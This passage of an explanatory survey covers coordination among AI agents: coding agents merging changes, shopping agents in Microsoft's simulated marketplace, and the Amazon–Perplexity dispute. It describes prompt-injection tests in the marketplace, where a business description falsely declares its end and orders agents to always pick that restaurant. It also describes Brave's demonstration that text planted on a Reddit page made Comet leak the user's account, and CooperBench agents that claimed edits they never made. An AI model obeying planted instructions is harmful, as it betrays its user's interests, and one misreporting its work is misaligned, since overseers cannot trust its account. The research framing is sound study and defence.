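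A2A helps less when agents work side by side than when one delegates a job to another. The partners in the warehouse, the maze and the soccer league had to divide a job and adjust to each other as they worked. A2A would let them exchange messages about this, but it has no rules for deciding who does what or who goes first.

Many agents cannot use A2A with each other. The search for public cards suggests that most companies have no agent that a stranger can contact this way. Even two A2A agents may fail to connect if one supports only version 0.3 and the other only version 1.0, because the newer version changed the message format. A developer can prevent this by supporting both versions, which the official software allows.

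Credentials are another barrier, because a haulier may refuse requests from anyone without an account, and the companies must deal with each other to set one up before their agents can interact. This is a form of prior coordination, although it settles only who may send requests, not how to do the work. The specification makes authentication optional, so a company could accept the risk of taking requests from anyone.

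Robotaxis are even further from having a shared protocol, since they apparently cannot exchange messages with other companies' cars. A2A alone would not determine which car should reverse, and the cars would have to decide within seconds.

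## Coding agents at work on the same software

Coding agents can affect each other's work without A2A or any other message channel, because they can change the same program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit a project's files and run commands. In February 2026, GitHub, a website where developers store and share software projects, added Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex alongside its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub (2026), a user can assign an issue, such as a reported fault, to one of the three agents or to all of them. Each agent then submits a draft of its changes for a person to review.

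Agents that work on the same issue produce rival solutions, and GitHub's *Pick your agent* recommends this as a way to compare them. Agents are more like teammates when developers give them different issues in the same project. One of the warehouse's developers might ask Claude to change how a program weighs pallets while another asks Codex to change how it loads lorries. Nobody has told either agent about the other, but both changes have to work in the same program.

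Such meetings were rare across a large set of GitHub projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed in 2,807 projects. Of about 581,000 pairs of proposals that were open at the same time, only 0.5% came from different companies' agents, and these pairs occurred in 122 projects. The data probably predate GitHub's February launch, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contributed only 459 of the proposals. Mixed pairs may be more common now.

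### From separate copies to one program

Most software projects use git, a program that keeps every saved version of the project's files. Each agent usually gets its own working copy, so its half-finished edits don't affect anyone else's work. When it has changes worth keeping, it saves them as a commit, which records which lines changed, who changed them and when. It then opens a pull request to ask the project's owners to merge its commits, which means adding them to the main version.

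Developers also write tests, small programs that run part of the software and check the result. A test might check that the software calculates a total weight of 6,000 kg for twelve pallets of 500 kg each.

To merge two copies, git compares each with the version they both started from. If the agents changed different parts of the code, git keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines, or one edited a file that the other deleted, git reports a conflict and somebody has to decide what to keep. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent whose commit caused the conflict has to fetch the latest main version, resolve the conflict and submit its work again.

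Xu and colleagues took one pair of overlapping proposals from each of 716 projects and tried to merge them. Git reported conflicts in 41.7% of pairs written by different companies' agents and 19.8% of pairs written by the same company's. The difference may come partly from the projects, because projects that attract several companies' agents may also be busier or less organised.

### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

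Git compares text and does not check what the program does. Suppose the warehouse's program has a function (a named piece of code that other parts can use) that returns a pallet's weight in kilograms. The warehouse is installing new scales, so a developer asks Claude to make the function return grams. Claude changes the function and updates every part of the program that uses it. Its test checks that a 500 kg pallet now gives 500,000, and passes.

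Meanwhile, Codex is adding a check that rejects any load over 18,000 kg. In its copy, the function still returns kilograms. Its test loads twelve pallets of 500 kg, and the check accepts the 6,000 kg total, so this test passes too.

Codex wrote its check in a new file, so git merges the two changes without a conflict. In the merged program, the twelve pallets weigh 6,000,000, so the check rejects the load for exceeding 18,000.

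Each agent did its job correctly on the program it could see, but Codex's test now fails. The developers will find the problem if they rerun all the tests after the merge. If the test had used a made-up total instead of calling the function, it would still pass, and warehouse staff would discover the problem when the program would not load a lorry.

Cases like this are easy to construct but may be rare in finished work. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a popular toolkit for making websites. Combining two agents' changes caused a new failure in 97% of runs. They also tried 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had already accepted, and found only one such failure in 834 runs. Reviewers had probably dealt with most clashes before accepting the changes, so the second figure does not measure how often agents create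 them. On the constructed tasks, a message describing the other agent's finished change fixed 82% of runs.

### What is hidden before the merge

A coding agent working in a separate copy of the program cannot see the effects of its partner's work, because the partner's edits do not change its files. The warehouse robot can at least see a shelf fill up. The coding agent starts with a complete view of the program, but this view goes out of date as its partner works. During this time, a method like ATPO would have nothing to learn from.

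An agent sees all of its partner's work at the merge, as a list of every changed line, or earlier if the partner publishes a draft and the agent looks at it. The list leaves out the partner's reasoning, the attempts it abandoned and often the request it was working on. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) adds that existing datasets of pull requests do not show how agents divided the work beforehand.

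### CooperBench: two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents cope with this isolation. The researchers wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents work in separate copies of the code, and each adds one feature. The features usually require changes to overlapping code, but the researchers confirmed that one program could contain both. The agents can message each other at any time. Once the agents finish, the researchers merge the two copies, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts, and run the tests for both features.

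The table shows the share of tasks in which both features worked. Each model was paired only with a copy of itself.

| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

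Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents. Dividing the work does not have to reduce success this much. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions.

Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not raise the success rate. The agents mostly discussed where to edit and said too little about what the code should do. In one task, two agents were extending a function that groups items in a list, such as users by city. One was adding an option to treat capital and lowercase letters as different, and this option should have been off by default. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and files. The second agent wrote that the capital-letters option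 was on by default, and the task failed because the first never corrected this, which would have taken one sentence.

Some agents did not use what their partners had told them. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent that knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not carrying it out. They attributed another 32% to an agent that did not do what it had promised. In one case, an agent said it had added a check at particular lines, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner could not have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

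In May, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun that used GPT-5.5 and let the agents fetch each other's commits through git. Pairs succeeded in 51% of tasks and single agents in 56%. The gap was much smaller than in January, but the model and the access to commits had both changed, so it is unclear which change narrowed it. Access to commits also caused a new problem in 32% of pairs, where the agents copied from each other until both submitted identical code with only one feature left.

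Teams in which one agent had the job of combining the work reached 61%, better than single agents. Assigning that role in advance is a form of prior coordination, so we can infer little from this result about agents that meet as strangers.

### How much should each agent see?

CooperBench's agents know they have a partner, but *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents that do not. Peter Stone, who helped set out the ad hoc teamwork challenge in 2010, is a co-author. The study has 155 tasks, each with two requests that could come from different developers. In 85 tasks, the requests call for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. In the other 70, each agent's change depends on the other's.

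One pair of conflicting requests concerns a name-validation function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. One developer wants the function to reject names with accented letters, and another wants an option to accept names with dots. Working separately, one agent rewrote the function and the other added the option to the old version. Each change passed its own tests, but no automatic merge of the two passed both sets. When one agent started from the other's finished code, the result passed both.

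The table gives success rates in percent. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 tasks. The open-weight figures average six combinations of model and coding software on all 155 tasks. Both agents in a pair always used the same model.

| How the agents worked | Opus 4.8, conflicting | Opus 4.8, dependent | Open-weight, conflicting | Open-weight, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
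| Together, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Together, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Together, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Together, with messages and the partner's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| In turn, seeing the partner's code | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| In turn, seeing the code and its edit history | 50 | 77 | 53 | 69 |

Messages helped less than the partner's finished code did, partly because the agents read them too late. In the Opus runs, agents left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit.

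The last two rows separate the effects of a partner's edits, which are visible in the code, from the edits themselves, which are listed in the history. Seeing the code made a large difference, but seeing the history as well brought no overall benefit. This fits the results for BOPA, which did well without seeing its partner's actions as long as it could see the state. With the history, agents removed most of their partner's latest additions in 30% of hand-overs, compared with 15% without it. The transcripts suggest that they often took these edits for failed attempts at their own task.

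Knowing the partner's request helped agents a great deal, which suggests that the partner's hidden goal was a bigger obstacle than its hidden actions. But the researchers also told the agents that knew the request to solve both problems together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing it. In 15% of these agents' conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

Taking turns solves the problem by removing the isolation, but with a hundred agents on one project, the last would have to wait for 99 others. This may still be the better choice for small teams. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) found that, on 14 closely linked tasks, every design in which agents worked at the same time did worse than the designs in which they took turns.

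### Different companies' models in one workspace

Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, let two agents edit the same live files at the same time instead of working in separate copies. Each agent could see the other's changes immediately, claim files and post messages. The main task was to write a financial ledger, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs of Sonnet agents averaged 0.669 in the shared workspace, compared with 0.544 for a single agent and 0.456 for pairs that worked in separate copies, which the researchers combined afterwards. Pairs in a live workspace without the tools to claim files and post messages averaged 0.575.

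The result for separate copies is probably worse than it would be in practice. When both agents had written the same file, the researchers kept only the later version, whereas git would have reported a conflict.

Cho and Lee also paired models from different companies. Sonnet scored 0.721 with OpenAI's Codex and 0.542 with Google's Gemini. Each pairing had only three runs, and scores for pairs of Sonnets varied widely from run to run, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini crashed at first because the workspace's server used a message format that Google's software did not accept, but a one-line change to the server fixed this.

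There is little other evidence on mixed pairs. CooperBench's design allows them, but its published results include none. Xu and colleagues studied real mixed pairs but counted only the conflicts that git could detect.

### Instruction files, tests and history

Agents that have never planned together can still share written instructions from the project's owner. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises anyone running several sessions on a project to choose a rule for avoiding collisions and write it in that file. The rule might be that only one session edits, each session owns certain files, each works in its own copy, or one session or a person merges all the finished work.

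These files let the project's owner set rules for everyone who works on the project, so Anthropic and OpenAI do not have to agree on anything. If the warehouse's file had said that all weights are in kilograms, Claude would have had a reason to question the request for grams. But a rule affects another company's agent only if that agent reads the same file. A rule that assigns files to particular agents falls outside ad hoc teamwork, because it divides the work in advance.

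Tests specify what the program must do, and running them gives an agent something close to a reward signal. This signal can mislead before the merge, because it covers only the agent's own copy. Mediratta and colleagues let some agents use the same tests that would later grade their work. A single Opus agent given both requests and these tests solved 98% of the conflicting tasks, while two agents working separately, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%.

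The project's history shows how its developers usually do things, such as which units they use, but not what another agent is doing now. Some systems therefore have agents use git to announce work before they finish it. According to course slides from UT Austin, agents in an Anthropic experiment wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and each agent claimed a task by committing a small file with its name in it. *Before the Pull Request* presents grite, a tool that also keeps shared task records in git. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare what they intend to change before they write any code, because working in separate copies of the code does not by itself show whether two plans are compatible.

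### How closely this matches the hidden-action setting

Coding agents that work in separate copies of the same program are probably the closest deployed match so far to ad hoc teamwork with unseen partners. They work side by side on one program but cannot watch each other, whereas robotaxis share a street and A2A agents mostly hand jobs over. The match ends when the agents' changes are merged, or earlier if developers let the agents read each other's commits.

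The task is also much clearer than in ATPO's tests. A coding agent gets a written request, so it does not have to infer its own task from its partner's behaviour. It lacks its partner's request, but a developer could often supply that by pasting in a paragraph.

Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than physical ones. Git keeps the earlier versions, so the developers can remove the change to grams in minutes, while a pallet sent out on the wrong lorry has to be driven back.

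A person can also step in, which neither CooperBench nor Mediratta and colleagues' experiments allowed. On GitHub, users can follow an agent's session live. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent asks for a review when it finishes and revises its work in response to comments. But a reviewer who looks at one pull request at a time could miss a clash, approving both the change to grams and the lorry check because each is correct by itself. Still, a person has to choose if one developer wants names with dots accepted everywhere and another wants them rejected everywhere, because the agents cannot satisfy both, however well they coordinate.

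## Shopping agents and sellers with different interests

A shopping agent, which finds and buys things for a person, fits the assumption of a common goal less well than a warehouse robot or a coding agent does. The shopper and the shop both want a sale, but the shopper gains from a lower price and the shop from a higher one. In contrast, two developers who disagree about which names a program should accept still both want the program to work.

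### Why a helpful buyer can lose money

Suppose the warehouse's agent is looking for a used pallet truck. The truck would be worth £300 to the warehouse, and a dealer would sell one for anything above £200. Any price in between leaves both better off. At £250 each gains £50, while at £290 the dealer gains £90 and the warehouse £10. The combined gain is always £100, so a team reward that added the two gains would give the warehouse's agent no reason to prefer one price to another.

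A good ad hoc agent works out its partner's goal and helps with it, which would cost the warehouse even more. The dealer wants a high price, so the warehouse's agent would help most by paying £299. Sharing information carries a similar risk. The agent has to reveal how heavy the pallets are, or the dealer may offer the wrong truck. But if it also reveals that the warehouse would pay £300, the dealer has no reason to ask for less.

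Bargaining hard can also lose the agent a deal. Suppose the agent can make only one offer and doesn't know the dealer's lowest price, which is equally likely to be £200 or £280.

| Offer | Chance that the dealer accepts | Warehouse's average gain | Dealer's average gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £210 | 50% | £45 | £5 | £50 |
| £290 | 100% | £10 | £50 | £60 |

Of these two offers, £210 is better for the warehouse, even though the dealer refuses it half the time and both sides then miss a sale that would have benefited them. An agent that maximised the combined gain would offer £290, which would leave the warehouse £35 worse off on average.

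### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to test language models as agents for customers and businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search results give only names and descriptions, so the agent has to ask the restaurants for other details.

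A purchase is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it meets the customer's whole request, and nothing if it misses any part. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the customer gains $13 by buying them for $9 at a suitable restaurant, and loses $9 by paying the same price at one without live music. The main score adds up the customers' gains and leaves out the businesses' profits, whereas the 2010 test by Stone and colleagues scores the whole team.

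The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open-weight models.

When the six proprietary models had to search for themselves, they earned more for customers than two simple rules. One rule picked at random among businesses that sold the right items, and the other picked the cheapest of these businesses. When the researchers instead gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total.

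Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally make better purchases.

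### The first offer usually wins

The agents also bought too quickly. Across the models, they accepted the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers more than the others, but when hiring contractors it still took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

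The businesses in the test of search order were identical. If those in the test of offer order were identical too, customers lost nothing there when their agents took the first offer. They would lose out in a market where offers differ. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. A business that knew an agent took the first offer could also raise its price, because the agent would not wait for a cheaper one.

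Each business in the simulation starts with its own price list, so the study shows more about how agents choose a seller than how they haggle.

### False awards and planted instructions

The researchers rewrote some of the businesses' descriptions to test whether businesses could cheat. Some versions included fake awards, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained a prompt injection, which is text written to pass for an instruction to the model. One had a notice that the business description had ended, followed by an instruction that customers' agents must always choose this restaurant.

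Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and the cheating business usually averaged less than one of three possible payments, though the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

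Sonnet 4.5 ignored false claims but in some cases took the first offer every time, so an agent that is hard to fool can still be a poor buyer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better in both respects.

A seller can also mislead an agent simply by lying. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives the example of a person who asks an agent for the cheapest room in a hotel. The hotel could plant a message on its page saying that the guest has changed their mind and wants a big suite. But it could also lie about which rooms are free, which would fool a human guest too. Agents create a new problem on booking sites that list many owners' properties, because one owner can plant text that steers the agent away from the other owners' properties.

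### A customer that may be an agent

In the simulated market, every customer uses an agent, but a real online shop may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent is clicking. This problem is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Rijo (2026) describes how it works in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out these instructions on the user's computer, so Amazon receives requests from the same place as when the user shops without the assistant.

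Browsers also send each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the browser. According to Amazon's complaint, Comet's string names Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork explains that new browsers often imitate established ones because some sites turn off features for browsers they do not recognise. Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no documented way that Comet identifies itself to people or websites.

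Amazon can therefore see every click on its site without knowing whether a person or an agent made it. The situation is nearly the opposite with A2A, where agents identify themselves but most of their actions stay hidden. Research on ad hoc teamwork does not normally cover a partner like Comet, because it assumes the ad hoc agent knows that it has partners.

Amazon can sometimes detect an agent anyway. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it.

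### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Amazon argues that it needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can protect its customers, particularly from criminals who hijack an agent. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration of such a hijacking by Brave, another browser company. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and text planted on the page led Comet to hand over the user's Perplexity account and email.

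Perplexity responds that the assistant works for the user. CX Dive quotes a company post that accuses Amazon of not believing in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee". PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of putting advertisements and upselling ahead of efficient shopping.

Amazon probably cares about money as well as security. It gains from a sale whether a person or an agent places the order, but sellers also pay it to show their products near the top of the search results, and an agent can skip those paid listings. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites. Amazon's relationship with Comet's users resembles the one between the dealer and the warehouse. Amazon and the users both gain if the order goes through,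 but they disagree about what the shopper should see before buying.

If a shopping agent identifies itself, the shop could send it a clean list of products and prices, which would save time and prevent mistakes. The shop could also block the agent or quote it higher prices.

### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that a district court ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to stop using Comet's agent to make purchases on Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order eight days later and threw it out on 4 August.

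The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. The court held that Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person, so it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's complaint states that those terms already require agents to identify themselves, but the ruling does not settle whether Amazon can enforce that requirement.

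The appeals court's decision lifted the ban on Comet but did not end the lawsuit. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers.

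Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared such assistants to food delivery apps and argued that they should respect a business's decision not to take part. The block shows that Amazon can recognise at least some agents that do not identify themselves, though it may be missing others.

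### Teammates with different goals

If two agents may have different goals, each must first decide whether to cooperate. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* extends ad hoc teamwork to this situation. Its example is sharing a journey with a friend, which makes sense only if you are both going the same way.

The researchers used two games on a grid. In one, two agents score at a corner only if both go there. Each corner is worth either 1 point or nothing to an agent, and its value may differ between the two agents. The centre square is worth 0.2 points, and an agent can claim it alone. An agent cannot move again once it reaches a corner or the centre, so it should head for a corner worth 1 point only if the chance that its partner will join it is above 20%. In the other game, agents collect apples, oranges and plums, and each agent may value different fruits. Some fruits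 take two agents to collect.

In these games, a goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can either reach it alone or find a partner who also wants it. The agent can always see its partner and a slightly noisy cue to the partner's goals.

The researchers' method, GRILL, trains the agent in two stages. First, a neural network learns from recordings of other agents. The recordings aren't labeled with those agents' goals, so the network groups stretches of play by apparent goal and learns to imitate the moves that lead to each one. The agent then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. The split makes sense because everyone reaches an apple the same way, but whether to go for it depends on who wants apples.

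The researchers trained each method 20 times and tested it when the partner shared all of the agent's goals, some of them or none. In the corner game, GRILL and three other methods did about equally well when at least some goals overlapped. When no goals overlapped, agents trained with each method often went to a corner and waited for a partner that had no reason to come. PPO, which does not model its partner, chose the right square less than 30% of the time.

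GRILL had a much clearer lead in the fruit game, where over 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. But when the partner did share its goals, GRILL too often settled for fruit it could collect alone.

A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the partner's actions. In the fruit game, it scored 5.5% more than GRILL with the usual cue to the partner's goals, 95% more with a very noisy cue and 143% more with no cue. Watching a partner can help a lot when its goal is hidden, at least in a game where the agent can see everything. A shopping agent sees only the pages and offers a seller chooses to show it, not how the seller arrived at them, so it has much less to watch.

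### Where cooperation ends

GRILL's agents decide whether a partner shares any of their goals, and a shopping agent has to decide the same about a seller before it spends time negotiating. Ad hoc teamwork also describes the parts of a sale where both sides have the same interest. The warehouse and the dealer both lose if the truck is too weak for the pallets or arrives at the wrong address, and their agents can prevent this as any other teammates would.

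The price is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. GRILL's agents lose nothing when their partners succeed, except when they occasionally race for the same fruit. A dealer also has a reason to adapt against the buyer. If the dealer's agent notices that the warehouse's agent always takes the first offer, it will start higher next time. A buying agent that treated dealers as fixed types, as ATPO treats its partners, might conclude that it had met an expensive dealer when its own habit had raised the price. Its designer could add a dealer that exploits this habit to the library, but a cleverer dealer could then exploit the new policy. Choosing an offer here requires a theory of bargaining, in which each side's best choice depends on how the other will respond.

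Deception causes trouble even when the price is fair. GRILL's cue errs only at random, whereas a seller can choose what to say for its effect on the buyer. Suppose the warehouse's agent thinks a used truck has a 50% chance of being sound, and the dealer's agent says it is sound. If the warehouse's agent treats this statement like the shelf sensor, which is right 90% of the time, it will raise the probability to 90%, and to 99.9% after three such statements. But if the dealer calls every truck sound, the statements are worthless as evidence and the probability should stay at 50%.

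The warehouse can protect itself with an independent inspection, a right to return the truck, and a limit on what its agent may spend without asking. Bansal and colleagues also see benefits in having agents assist people instead of replacing them, especially for high-stakes purchases. Instructions planted in a seller's page are harder to guard against because, as Educated Guesswork points out, a shopping agent has to read the page to buy anything from it.
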